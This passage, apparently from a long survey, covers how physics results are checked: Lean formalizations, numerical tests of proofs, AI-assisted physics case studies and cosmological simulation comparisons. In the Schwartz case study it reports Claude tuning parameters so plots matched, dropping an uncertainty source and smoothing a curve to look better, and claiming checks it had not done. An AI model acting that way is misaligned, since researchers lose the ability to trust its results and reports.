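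V has a lowest value in each direction, but these values fall without limit as the direction approaches the one in which the fields are equal. Someone who tested a thousand directions on a computer would find a finite minimum in every one. Tooby-Smith's replacement criterion, which has been checked in Lean, requires a single lower limit that holds in all directions.

The mistake probably does little practical damage, because it affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the quartic part, for which the 2006 conclusions still hold. Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has exposed in a research-level physics paper. That is doubtful, because Paulson (2020), in *Errors discovered as a result of formalization*, had already reported a significant error that one of his postdocs found in a quantum games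 paper with nearly a thousand citations. Paulson linked to an Isabelle formalization of the work.

Tooby-Smith also worries that many physics papers contain similar errors, since this was one of the first papers that anyone had tried to formalize. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it is still uncomfortable evidence because he wasn't looking for a mistake.

### Formalizing the Seiberg–Witten solution

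Douglas applied Lean to a result that nobody is close to proving. In 1994 Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten worked out the exact low-energy behaviour of a theory that resembles theories of the nuclear forces but adds supersymmetry, a symmetry between matter particles and force carriers. The theory doesn't describe the real world, but physicists value it because they can solve it, while the realistic theories are too hard to solve.

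The theory has many possible states of lowest energy, labelled by a complex number u. In each of them, the physics at low energies looks much like electromagnetism, with a coupling τ that sets how strongly charges interact. Physicists could already calculate τ approximately where the interaction is weak. Seiberg and Witten found it exactly for every u. They identified τ with a number that describes the shape of a doughnut-like surface, given by

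y² = (x² − u)² − Λ⁴

where Λ is the energy scale of the theory. The surface pinches at exactly two values, u = Λ² and u = −Λ², and at each of these a magnetically charged particle loses its mass.

Douglas separates what Lean proves from what he assumes, and separates the physical assumptions from the mathematical ones.

| Part of the argument | Examples | Where a reader finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight physical postulates | The surface pinches only where a charged particle becomes massless; the exact answer matches the approximate one at weak coupling | In the conditions of the theorems |
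| Five mathematical axioms | Classical theorems that Mathlib lacks, such as one that Carl Jacobi proved about elliptic functions | In Lean's axiom report |
| Proved results | A suitable τ exists and is essentially unique; the surface pinches only at ±Λ² | In the theorems |

He also keeps a dictionary that pairs each physical term with a mathematical object, so that no physical assumption is hidden in a definition. Lean's axiom report lists only the mathematical assumptions, so a reader has to look elsewhere for the physical ones. The report can look fine even if a physical postulate is absurd.

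The central theorem is that the postulates determine τ almost completely. Its proof uses a function λ that takes the same value at many different inputs, just as a clock face looks the same every twelve hours. The postulates imply that λ(τ(u)) = 2Λ²/(u + Λ²), so any two candidates for τ give the same value of λ at every u. If two people keep a running count of hours and their clocks always match, their counts differ by a fixed multiple of twelve. Similarly, two candidates for τ differ by one fixed transformation. This transformation only changes which charges physicists call electric and which they call magnetic.

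Formalization also clarified what some of the assumptions contribute. Seiberg and Witten had assumed that the surface pinches at just one pair of points. Douglas derives this for surfaces described by a standard type of equation. The way τ changes around the points allows one pair or seven but not two, and the way the theory scales with Λ allows one or two but not seven, so both conditions are needed to show that there is only one pair.

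Several early drafts of the postulates turned out to be empty. One postulate requires the exact answer to equal the approximate one plus corrections of a certain form. In the draft, the first correction could be any function, so it could absorb any difference and every candidate passed. Lean accepted this because an empty condition is not a logical error. Douglas fixed it by specifying how each correction changes with scale. In another draft, τ had a single value for each u. An outside review found that τ would then have to be constant, which describes a theory with no interactions.

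To look for errors in the assumptions, Douglas ran 278 numerical checks to 30 or 40 digits, using software that shares no code with the Lean files. Twice, the mistake was in the checking software. One set of mathematical axioms passed 62 checks, but an AI model that Douglas used as a hostile reviewer found that the set left out conditions needed for the intended theorems.

These checks mostly concern the mathematics. The main evidence for the physics is that three separate methods give the same solution: the weak-coupling approximation, a sum over field configurations called instantons, and the geometry of the surface. Mathematicians have since proved that the instanton sum reproduces Seiberg and Witten's answer, but it is still an assumption that either of them describes the original field theory. The theory does not describe the real world, so no experiment can test it, and physicists'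 confidence in the solution rests on the agreement between calculations.

Douglas argues that this way of working is a sound standard for validating AI-generated results in theoretical physics. In his view, an AI system typically errs by presenting an invented assumption as a derived result, since software can already catch bad algebra. His method is well suited to catching that mistake, because Lean rejects any step that depends on an undeclared assumption.

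But Douglas tried the method on a thirty-year-old result whose assumptions experts had already worked out, and he completed it only for the simplest version of the theory. That does not test whether physicists would notice a plausible but false postulate in a new derivation. He also used Claude heavily to develop the formalization and the paper, and other AI models for some of the reviewing.

Formalizing a derivation cannot show that its postulates are true. If two postulates contradict each other, someone may discover this by deriving `False` from them, but this will not expose a false postulate that is consistent with the rest. Nineteenth-century astronomers calculated Mercury's orbit from Newton's law of gravity, and the observed orbit was slightly different. Any proof assistant's kernel would have accepted a formal version of a correct calculation, because the error was in the law.

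Douglas hopes to replace some of his postulates with more basic ones. For example, one postulate relies on a lower limit on the masses of charged particles, which follows from the algebra of supersymmetry. Such replacements would shorten the list of assumptions, but physicists would still have to assume that the theory exists.

### How much physics has been formalized?

Formalized physics is still a small field, according to *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026). Physlib, the main physics library for Lean, covers basic electromagnetism and parts of string theory, quantum field theory and quantum information. Douglas and three colleagues have formalized the construction of a quantum field in four dimensions, but its particles don't interact, which avoids the hardest problem. Another group checked a corrected proof of the generalized quantum Stein's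 lemma, a result about telling quantum states apart. People had found the gap in the original proof before the formalization began.

Contributors to Physlib can take the equations of a particular model as premises and prove what follows, without first deriving those equations from fundamental laws. Somebody else can later derive them from a deeper theory. This makes the work manageable, but each theorem then describes nature only as well as its model does.

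Krippendorf and colleagues report that AI systems are now very good at proving a statement once it is written in Lean, but less reliable at choosing the definitions, because Lean gives them no feedback on that choice. Physicists therefore test a definition by proving that it has the expected special cases, symmetries and limits, as they traditionally do when checking a formula.

These checks, too, can be circular. Krippendorf and colleagues warn about theorems that sound like physical laws but only restate a definition that already contains the law. Calculating T as 1 − R and then citing T + R = 1 as a check is the same mistake.

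Two of the three have a stake in the field, since Tooby-Smith started Physlib and Sarra works for a company that develops formalization tools. That makes their account of the weaknesses more convincing.

### Testing the key steps of a long proof

Even a published proof may not settle an argument among physicists if few of them can follow it. For example, physicists have argued about whether strong disorder can prevent a system of many interacting quantum particles from ever reaching thermal equilibrium. In 2016 John Imbrie published a proof that it can in a chain of spins, given an assumption about the energy levels. Three years later, new numerical work cast doubt on the whole idea. Imbrie tried to explain his proof to a group of physicists in Florence, but his methods were too unfamiliar to convince them that it settled the question.

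Shivaji Sondhi, who was in that audience, later tried another approach with Antonello Scardicchio. In *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), they recalculated the central quantity in a more recent, human-written proof by De Roeck, Giacomin, Huveneers and Prośniak. That proof establishes the weaker claim that heat doesn't flow normally through certain disordered chains, because occasional stretches almost block it.

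The proof works if the probability of these stretches falls exponentially with their length, because a long chain then contains enough of them to obstruct the heat. If the probability falls faster, the proof fails.

A stretch blocks heat if it has no resonances. A resonance occurs when flipping some spins hardly changes the energy, so even a weak disturbance can flip them. The proof removes the disturbance in a series of steps. Each step divides by the energy changes caused by flipping spins, so it fails if one of those changes is close to zero. Scardicchio and Sondhi wrote a program that carries out a similar procedure on random chains of up to 32 spins and records where it fails.

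They could work out the failure rate of the first step by hand. A single spin is resonant if

|h ± J ± J′| < t/2

for some choice of the signs. Here t is the strength of the disturbance, h is the local field, and J and J′ are the spin's couplings to its two neighbours. All three are random numbers between −1 and 1. The sum of three such numbers has a probability density of 3/8 near zero, so it lands in this range, which has width t, with probability of about 3t/8. There are four choices of sign, which gives a failure rate of 3t/2 per spin. The simulated chains agreed.

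They relied mainly on the program for the later steps. The failure rates fell quickly from step to step when t was small, and the probability of having no resonance fell exponentially with length, as the proof requires. For 32 spins and t = 0.03, the proof guarantees a probability of at least 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The measured rate gives 0.127, about 10¹³ times higher.

This supports the mechanism behind the proof but does not check the proof line by line. The program removes the disturbance in a different order from the proof, and it resolved only the first four steps of a procedure with no fixed end. It also ignores very small terms, and keeping more of them raised the failures at the third step by about a quarter.

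One set of the proof's conditions was too complicated to test, so Scardicchio and Sondhi instead tested a consequence, that the long-range parts of the transformation shrink exponentially. These parts did shrink, but in one comparison they were 59 or 470 times larger than the proof's formula allows, depending on how one matches the two definitions of the disturbance. Scardicchio and Sondhi suspect that their steps don't correspond to the proof's, but they haven't confirmed this.

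They recommend the same approach for machine-generated proofs, even those a proof assistant has checked. Recalculating an important quantity by familiar methods can help physicists see why the result holds and whether the formal statement matches the physical claim, because the calculation starts from the physical system rather than the proof. If someone had formalized the wrong model, for instance, the calculated probability might contradict the theorem.

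Such a test can detect more errors when the theorem's bound is tighter. Here the guaranteed probability is so far below the measured one that the comparison would still look fine even if the proof had a serious mistake in its constants. The test is better at checking whether the probability falls exponentially, which also matters most for the flow of heat. Scardicchio and Sondhi wrote their code with considerable help from Claude, and they have invited other physicists to write separate programs and repeat the calculation on longer chains.

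## What has happened when AI systems did theoretical physics?

Physicists have documented three cases from the winter of 2025–26 well enough to compare them with Douglas's view that AI systems err mainly by inventing assumptions. In one, nobody has found a mistake. In another, a physicist found many mistakes before he published. In the third, a critic found a serious problem after a journal had printed the paper.

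### A formula for gluons

A scattering amplitude is a complex number that physicists calculate for a collision in which certain particles come in and others go out. The square of its size gives the probability of that outcome. To calculate it, physicists draw every way the particles could interact, turn each drawing (a Feynman diagram) into a formula, and add the formulas. Diagrams without closed loops are the simplest and give the "tree-level" amplitude. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles, but most of the terms often cancel, leaving a short formula.

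Gluons carry the strong nuclear force. Each has plus or minus helicity, depending on which way it spins relative to its motion. According to the textbooks, the tree-level amplitude is zero if exactly one gluon has minus helicity. Their argument is that each of the n gluons contributes a vector, and the formula pairs every vector with either another vector or a momentum. Physicists can choose the vectors so that pairing any two of them gives zero. A nonzero amplitude would then need n momenta, one for each vector, but a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2.

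Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found a loophole, because this choice of vectors is impossible if the momenta line up in a way they call half-collinear. The alignment needs a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, or momenta that are complex numbers. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026), in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, point out that the amplitudes are still zero in ordinary spacetime. No collider could therefore test the formula directly. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), says that the interaction "can in fact arise under specific conditions" but doesn't mention the second time dimension, so a reader could easily take it as a claim about real collisions. The amplitudes may still be useful, because physicists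 already build ordinary amplitudes out of three-particle ones that don't exist in ordinary spacetime either.

People chose the problem, suspected that the amplitudes weren't zero, and worked them out by hand for up to six gluons. The six-gluon expression has 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro then simplified these results for the case in which the minus gluon comes in and all the others go out. For four gluons, it rewrote

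½(sg₂₃ sg₄₁ + sg₁₂ sg₃₄)  as  ¼(sg₁₂ + sg₂₃)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁)

where each sg is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the two gluons named. The two versions agree because the momentum coming in must equal the momentum going out, which rules out every combination of signs for which they would differ. The new version is no shorter here, but for six gluons it replaces the 32 terms with a product of four brackets. GPT-5.2 Pro extended the pattern to any number of gluons:

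A = (1/2ⁿ⁻²) × the product, for m from 2 to n − 1, of (sg(m, m+1) + sg(1, 2…m))

The second sign in each bracket compares gluon 1 with the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. Half of each bracket is 1, 0 or −1, so A is too. (A is the amplitude without some standard factors.)

Fermat's formula for primes also worked for the first few cases, so the pattern needed a proof. An internal OpenAI model worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The proof starts from the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones and is equivalent to adding up the diagrams. It has three steps:

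1. Many terms of the recursion contain a string of factors, one for each place where the list of outgoing gluons can be cut in two. A factor is zero if a certain product for that cut is positive. A weighted sum of these products equals a variance, which is positive, so at least one product is positive and the whole term is zero.
2. Only one term of the recursion is left.
3. Each factor in that term equals a sign s if s agrees with another sign t, and zero if it doesn't. This is the same as (s + t)/2, which gives the brackets in the formula.

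The formula also passed tests that its form doesn't obviously satisfy. Under Steven Weinberg's soft theorem, for example, as one gluon's energy falls to zero, the amplitude becomes the one for the remaining gluons multiplied by a known factor. For the last gluon in the list, that factor is half the last bracket, and the rest of the product is the formula for one gluon fewer. The formula also satisfies the theorem for the other outgoing gluons, though this takes more work to check.

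The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). One of them, Andrew Strominger of Harvard, had picked a problem that the group understood well enough to state precisely but had failed to solve. An earlier version of ChatGPT "just fumbled" on it in spring 2025.

Two of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, but that matters little because the proof is short enough for specialists to read. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, calls the result "genuinely new". The follow-up papers provide less independent support than they might seem to. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (Miller, 2026) accepts the result, but Miller collaborates with Guevara. Brandhuber and colleagues used the formula as an input, so their paper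 doesn't test it independently. They did explain that common methods miss these amplitudes because they drop a tiny term from the expression for each internal line of a diagram, and here only that term remains. They did most of their calculations with Claude Opus 4.6 and confirmed the results themselves.

In March 2026 the same five authors published *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, about the hypothetical particles of gravity. They had given GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked for the gravitational version. The paper derives its main formula in two ways. One uses a symmetry and needs two extra assumptions, including that the symmetry applies to these amplitudes. The other uses the recursion and needs neither assumption, so their agreement supports the assumptions as well as the formula. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), most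 of the time between the two papers was spent on checking and writing up.

### Supervising Claude through a calculation

Matthew Schwartz, also at Harvard, tested whether an AI system could carry out a whole research calculation under supervision. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he directed Claude Opus 4.5 using only written instructions and never edited a file himself. He describes the project in *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website.

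When electrons and positrons collide, particles spray out, and physicists describe the shape of the spray with a number called the C-parameter. The distribution of this number has a kink, called the Sudakov shoulder, where the usual approximations fail. The task was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose it because he was confident he could do it himself. Experimenters have already measured the distribution, so physicists can test the prediction against data.

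Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 drew up a plan with 102 tasks, and by the end of the third day Claude had produced a professional-looking 20-page draft. Its curves matched those from a standard simulation program. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. Later he asked for a band showing the prediction's uncertainty. Claude left out one of the three sources of uncertainty because it made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve to make it look better.

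| Mistake in Claude's work | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Formulas in the draft differed from those in Claude's own notes | Schwartz told Claude to compare them file by file |
| The draft said that low-energy radiation changes C in direct proportion, when the effect is quadratic | Schwartz asked for the calculation from scratch |
| A document meant to verify the formulas used coefficients that weren't in the paper | Schwartz challenged it |
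| Some terms were missing, and a stray log(4π) remained | Schwartz went through the details himself, after Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed such errors |
| The central formula was wrong | Schwartz reviewed a revised draft, then spent hours confirming the problem |

The last and most serious mistake was in the paper's central formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Everything else in the paper depended on this formula. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz didn't see the problem at first. Claude corrected it once he said which part was wrong and asked for a new derivation.

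Claude also reported having verified things it had not checked. It tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz kept asking it to look again until it found no more. It didn't identify the checks specialists would expect, such as whether the result reduces to the known result when the calculation stops after a fixed number of terms. Claude did each check Schwartz named in about five minutes, and each one exposed mistakes.

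The project took 110 drafts and 50 to 60 hours of Schwartz's time. He estimates he would have needed three to five months without AI. The final paper came out on 5 January 2026. He considers it a valuable contribution, and other physicists have begun comparing its predictions with data. Much of the evidence that the errors are gone is still his own word, but his account of the failures is credible, since neither he nor Anthropic had an obvious reason to exaggerate them.

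### A test for the wrong property

In late 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu announced a paper in the journal *Physics Letters B* whose main idea, he said, had come from GPT-5. Standard quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that a combination of two states evolves into the same combination of what each state would become on its own. Some physicists have proposed small departures from this rule, and in the paper Hsu examines which of them are compatible with relativity.

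In relativity, observers moving at different speeds divide spacetime into successive moments differently, and the physics must not depend on the division. GPT-5 suggested using the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation, which can move the quantum state forward in one small region of space at a time. If no signal can pass between two regions, the result shouldn't depend on which one is updated first. The paper derives conditions that a law must meet for this to hold.

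Hsu had one model propose ideas and another check them. He used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, then added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*.

Jonathan Oppenheim, who works on the foundations of quantum theory, first objected that the paper answered an old question. In 1990 Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown that nonlinear changes to quantum mechanics would allow signals faster than light. If Alice and Bob share a pair of entangled particles, Alice's choice of measurement determines which set of states Bob's particle might be in. Ordinary quantum mechanics gives Bob the same statistics for either set, so he can't tell what she chose. A nonlinear law would generally change the two sets differently, so Bob could tell at once.

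On 7 December 2025 Oppenheim updated his post *We are in the era of Science Slop* with a more serious objection. He said that the paper's conditions detect nonlocality, meaning that events in one place depend directly on conditions somewhere else, rather than nonlinearity. Nonlinear laws therefore pass if they are local, and nonlocal ones fail only because they are nonlocal. In his view, the mathematics is correct but addresses a different question from the one in the paper.

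Hsu replied in the comments that the question deserves another look using quantum field theory, because physicists still propose nonlinear theories and impossibility theorems often turn out to have loopholes. Kaplan and Rajendran believe their recent nonlinear model escapes the 1990 argument, but Hsu said it fails the paper's conditions. He suggested that the conditions may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks.

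The first part of the reply is reasonable and answers the complaint that the question is old. The second part answers the more serious objection only if the Kaplan–Rajendran model is local, because Oppenheim agrees that the conditions exclude nonlocal laws. Hsu didn't address that point. The mathematician Peter Woit, in *Theoretical Physics Slop*, called the paper nonsense, but he relied on Oppenheim's analysis rather than offering his own.

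Hsu had warned that non-experts who use AI for frontier research will probably produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output". If Oppenheim is right, expertise wasn't enough either, because Hsu, five AI models and the journal's review all missed the problem. Oppenheim also missed it on his first reading.

### What exposed the errors

The physicists had worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons before GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a general formula, so a wrong guess would probably have contradicted one of those results. The recursion then provided an exact test for every larger number of gluons.

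Schwartz could also compare the theory with the simulation, which was a precise numerical test, but Claude could adjust the curve until it matched. Agreement was therefore weak evidence until Schwartz had checked how Claude got it. The limiting cases were more useful because they tested the formulas themselves.

The hardest mistakes to find were correct results applied where they didn't belong. Part of Schwartz's central formula came from a different system, and according to Oppenheim, Hsu's conditions test for a property other than nonlinearity. Someone who checks only the algebra will miss these mistakes. Douglas's method might have caught the first, because Claude would have had to declare that the borrowed part applied to the new system. It would help less with Hsu's paper, whose conclusion would still not be about nonlinearity even if every assumption were declared and every step were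 valid.

In both cases an expert noticed the problem. But a simple test could also have exposed the problem with Hsu's conditions, by applying them to a nonlinear, local law and comparing the result with Gisin and Polchinski's. Anyone could run that test once an expert had thought of it. Expert judgement and sharp tests are therefore only partly alternatives, since people often need the judgement to find the right test.

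### Claims from the autumn of 2026

Newer models have produced more ambitious claims, which outsiders have had less chance to examine. In September, Sabah's *Yapay zeka teorik fizikte ilk anlamlı başarısına imza attı* (2026) relayed a report by the science writer Ethan Siegel that a system based on language models had completed a calculation with nine loops. Each added loop makes the diagrams far more numerous and harder to evaluate. The article names neither the model nor the checks, so it gives little basis for judging the result.

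On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had taken a significant step towards solving the Millennium problem about Yang–Mills theory. Five outside physicists examined the proof and said on 10 November that they were satisfied with it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Mint also reports that the key insights seem to have come from human physicists. Its headline overstates the result, because a step towards a solution doesn't establish that the theory is trustworthy.

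Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who is affiliated with Stanford University and works for OpenAI, posted an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity on 25 November. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that he used about 400 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) while working on it with GPT-6 Astra. The usual ways of combining gravity with quantum mechanics produce infinities that physicists can't remove. Chandrasekaran starts from data on intersecting light cones, the surfaces that flashes of light trace out in spacetime, and claims to get a finite answer for a process with two gravitons that normally gives an infinite one. He also claims to recover the standard formula for the entropy of black holes and, at low energies, Einstein's equations.

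The last two are limiting cases with known answers, but quantum gravity physicists all know those answers in advance and aim for them. Other approaches also reproduce the entropy formula, so getting it right doesn't show that this approach is correct.

A critic quoted in iXBT's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) raises the more basic problem that the preprint does not prove that any consistent theory satisfies all its axioms together. One of these axioms is general relativity's requirement that the laws not depend on the choice of coordinates. If no such theory exists, the results describe nothing. The critic also says the preprint does not establish that its starting point leads to only one quantum theory.

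According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat*, Oppenheim wrote that the preprint doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity and that Claude had found more than ten problems in it. Woit called it a publicity stunt. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was struck that work that would once have taken years had taken a few months. These reactions came in the first few days, which is too little time to assess an 83-page calculation. But the critic's objection about the axioms is specific enough that Chandrasekaran could answer it by constructing a theory that satisfies them.

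### Can benchmarks supply an error rate?

None of these cases shows how often AI systems get physics wrong. People heard about them because they were successful or controversial, and nobody knows how many other attempts failed and went unreported. Strominger and Schwartz also chose their problems to suit the experiment. The models used in the three main cases are now out of date.

A benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers, can measure how often a system is right. An OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems covering classical physics, quantum mechanics and cosmology, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, which doesn't name the model. When the model disagreed with the experts' solutions, the researchers rechecked their own steps and sometimes found small calculation errors.

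This is an impressive score, but 50 problems are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Even if the problems were a random sample of their kind, one failure in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from almost zero to about one in ten. A benchmark also doesn't test the step that went wrong in Hsu's paper, because experts have already checked that each problem is well posed and has an answer.

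Sky News Arabia describes another experiment, closer to real research. A researcher asked ChatGPT and Claude to suggest ideas in high-energy physics, choose one and write a paper together. The models produced a draft within hours, and people then spent weeks checking its calculations.

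## How are simulations of the universe checked?

A cosmological simulation is a program that starts with the nearly uniform matter of the early universe and calculates how it gathered into galaxies. Cosmologists know the starting point roughly from radiation left over from that time, and they can see the outcome through telescopes. They need simulations to work out what a theory implies for the billions of years in between, because nobody can solve the equations by hand once matter starts to clump.

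### What a simulation calculates

Most of the matter in the universe is dark matter, an unidentified substance that astronomers detect only through its gravity. A simulation represents it with a limited number of heavy particles. At each time step, the program calculates the gravitational pull on every particle and moves the particle accordingly. For example, *Matter power spectrum and the challenge of percent accuracy* (Schneider, Teyssier and colleagues, 2015) followed about 8.6 billion particles in a cube 2.4 billion light-years across, starting when the universe was about 50 million years old.

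Each of these particles had nearly two billion times the mass of the Sun. When two of them pass close together, they deflect each other violently, which real dark matter wouldn't do. Programmers therefore weaken gravity below a certain distance, called the softening length, which is one of several numerical settings that correspond to nothing in nature.

Gas is harder to simulate because it also has pressure, forms shock waves and cools by giving off light. Some programs divide space into a grid and calculate the flow between cells, using smaller cells where matter is dense. Others represent the gas as particles, and still others use cells that move with the gas.

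Stars and black holes are far too small for any of these methods to resolve. In *The Aquila comparison Project* (Scannapieco, Wadepuhl and colleagues, 2011), even the gas was divided into lumps of 200,000 to 500,000 solar masses. Programmers therefore add recipes to represent the effects of these smaller objects. One recipe might turn a certain fraction of the gas into stars wherever it becomes dense enough, then heat the surrounding gas to represent exploding stars. This heating, known as feedback, stops more gas from forming stars. The recipes contain adjustable numbers that nobody can yet derive from basic physics.

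### Checking the program against its equations

Verifying a simulation begins with problems that have known solutions. On the largest scales, matter is still spread so evenly that theorists can calculate its clumping with approximate methods instead of a simulation. According to Schneider and colleagues, these methods are accurate for patterns longer than about 300 million light-years, so a program has to match their results at those scales. Scannapieco and colleagues complain that there are no similarly revealing test cases for the formation of a single galaxy. They also point out that grid and particle programs disagree even on some simple problems involving gas that doesn't cool.

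Programmers can also check whether a simulation obeys conservation laws. If a simulated system is isolated, its total energy and momentum should stay the same, and any drift is an error.

The most common test is convergence. Suppose a program calculates the density at the centre of a gas cloud on three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before.

| Grid spacing | Result | Change from the previous grid |
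|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | |
| 1/2 | 1.04 | −0.12 |
| 1/4 | 1.01 | −0.03 |

The second change is a quarter of the first. If the error is proportional to the spacing raised to a power p, each halving of the spacing divides the change by 2^p. Here 2^p = 4, so p = 2, which is called second-order convergence. If the pattern continues, the next changes will be −0.0075, −0.0019 and so on, which add up to −0.01, so the results are approaching 1.00.

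The rate of convergence also tests the code. If the third result had been 0.98, the change would only have halved, and the limit would be 0.92. A programmer who had chosen a second-order method would then suspect a mistake in the code.

Convergence tests can't detect an error in the equations, since a program with the wrong law of gravity can converge just as smoothly. They also take a lot of computation. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and the program usually needs twice as many time steps, so the work grows about sixteenfold.

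Recipes for star formation cause a further difficulty because a finer grid lets gas form denser clumps, which changes the rate at which the same recipe produces stars. In effect, the equations change with the grid. Scannapieco and colleagues ran every simulation at two resolutions, with gas particles about eight times lighter in the finer version. They found that convergence was "not particularly good" for any of the codes, and the galaxy often had a different shape at the two resolutions.

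### Giving several programs the same start

If different teams have written programs for the same equations, cosmologists can run the programs from identical starting conditions and compare the results. Schneider and colleagues did this for three widely used gravity codes: Ramses, which uses a grid; Pkdgrav3, which groups distant particles to save time; and Gadget3, which combines the two approaches.

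The main test compared the codes' power spectra, which measure how strongly matter clumps at each length scale. The codes agreed to within 1% for patterns longer than about 30 million light-years. Down to 3 million light-years, they agreed to within 3% for the present-day universe but differed by about 10% at the earliest time compared, when the universe was less than two billion years old. The codes agreed less well on where the clumps were, because gravity magnifies small differences in position over time.

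This agreement is impressive, since a comparison seven years earlier had found differences of more than 10% at the smallest of these scales, but it still falls short of the 1% accuracy that the new galaxy surveys need. The codes also leave out gas, and Schneider and colleagues say that black holes' effects on gas become important at scales below about 60 million light-years. At those smaller scales, the codes therefore agree closely on the solution to equations known to be incomplete.

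Schneider and colleagues published their starting conditions so that others could repeat the test. *GINKAKU* (2026) repeats it with a new gravity code and reports that comparisons with two established codes are consistent with the earlier study.

The Aquila project made a similar comparison for a galaxy with gas and stars. Teams ran thirteen simulations with nine codes, each team using its own latest recipes. All the simulations started from the same conditions, which lead to a halo (a large clump of dark matter) about as massive as the Milky Way's. The total mass of stars in the resulting galaxies ranged from about 40 billion to 300 billion times the mass of the Sun. Some galaxies had a prominent disc, while others were mostly a round bulge.

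Two pairs of runs in the project help to separate the causes. Gadget3 and another code, Arepo, used the same recipes but calculated the gas differently, and Gadget3 formed about half as many stars as Arepo. When the Ramses team added heating by a black hole to their recipe and left the rest of the code unchanged, the mass of stars fell by a factor of about five. The recipes therefore mattered more than the method of calculating the gas, though the method's effect was not negligible.

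Fifteen years later, the recipes are still a major source of disagreement. *The AGORA High-resolution Galaxy Simulations Comparison Project. IX* (2026) compares nine codes on another halo of about the Milky Way's mass. The codes share the starting conditions and much of the gas physics, but the paper identifies their recipes for feedback from stars as a key difference.

Codes seem to agree better on galaxy clusters. *Modeling Galaxy Formation in Cosmological Simulations with CRK-HACC* (2025) tested a newer code on a cluster that other teams had already simulated. When the simulations left out cooling and stars, the code agreed excellently with both grid codes and modern particle codes. When they included both, the codes still broadly agreed on the gas and stars, although the teams used a wide variety of recipes. The recipes probably matter less in clusters because much of the gas is too hot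 and thin to form stars. How far people can trust agreement between codes therefore depends on which object and property they compare.

### When simulations agree on the wrong answer

Schneider and colleagues warn against adjusting the settings of different codes until the results match, because the codes could then all give the same wrong answer. Smeenk and Gallagher, in *Epistemology of N-Body Cosmological Simulations*, raise the same worry about simulations in general, which may agree only because people have "tweaked" them all to give the same result. Codes can also share an error without this adjustment, as happened with subhaloes.

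A subhalo is a small clump of dark matter orbiting inside a larger halo. Many subhaloes contain a small satellite galaxy. Until about 1997, simulated haloes had almost no subhaloes, and many cosmologists blamed poor resolution. Finer simulations then produced far too many. Astronomers had counted 59 satellites of the Milky Way when the philosopher Marie Gueguen wrote *On Robustness in Cosmological Simulations* (Gueguen, 2020), while the simulations predicted several thousand subhaloes. Most cosmologists now think that many small subhaloes contain too few stars to see.

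By then the number of simulated subhaloes seemed reliable, because it no longer changed with resolution as long as each subhalo contained at least 50 to 100 particles. Yet about 65% of the subhaloes that had fallen into a larger halo some eight billion years ago in the simulations had vanished by the present day. Most researchers assumed that the larger halo's gravity had torn them apart.

Van den Bosch and Ogiya (2018), in *Dark Matter Substructure in Numerical Simulations*, tested this by removing almost everything else that could destroy a subhalo. They put a single subhalo on a circular orbit inside a fixed gravitational field, so it never met another subhalo or plunged suddenly towards the centre. Then they varied the strength of the field and the numerical settings separately.

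With enough particles and a short enough softening length, part of the subhalo always survived, even after the subhalo had lost more than 99.9% of its mass. On an orbit close to the centre, this took a million particles and a softening length of about 0.3% of the subhalo's characteristic radius. With coarser settings, the subhalo disappeared. Too much softening spreads out the subhalo's dense centre, so the surrounding gravity can pull it apart more easily. With too few particles, random unevenness in their positions grows over time, making some subhaloes lose too much mass and others too little. Van den Bosch and Ogiya concluded that most, and perhaps all, of the subhalo destruction in simulations was a numerical artefact.

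A comparison between codes could easily have missed this. Chiang, van den Bosch and Schive (2025), in *Universal numerical convergence criteria for subhalo tidal evolution*, repeated the study with a grid code, which has no softening length, and found that the size of the smallest cells has the same effect. Two codes with different methods but similar resolution would therefore tend to destroy the same subhaloes, and their agreement would wrongly seem to confirm that the destruction was real.

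### Does robustness count as evidence?

Scientists call a result robust if it stays the same when they change the assumptions or settings behind it. The biologist Richard Levins argued for relying on robustness in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If several models simplify reality in different ways and still agree, the simplifications probably aren't the reason.

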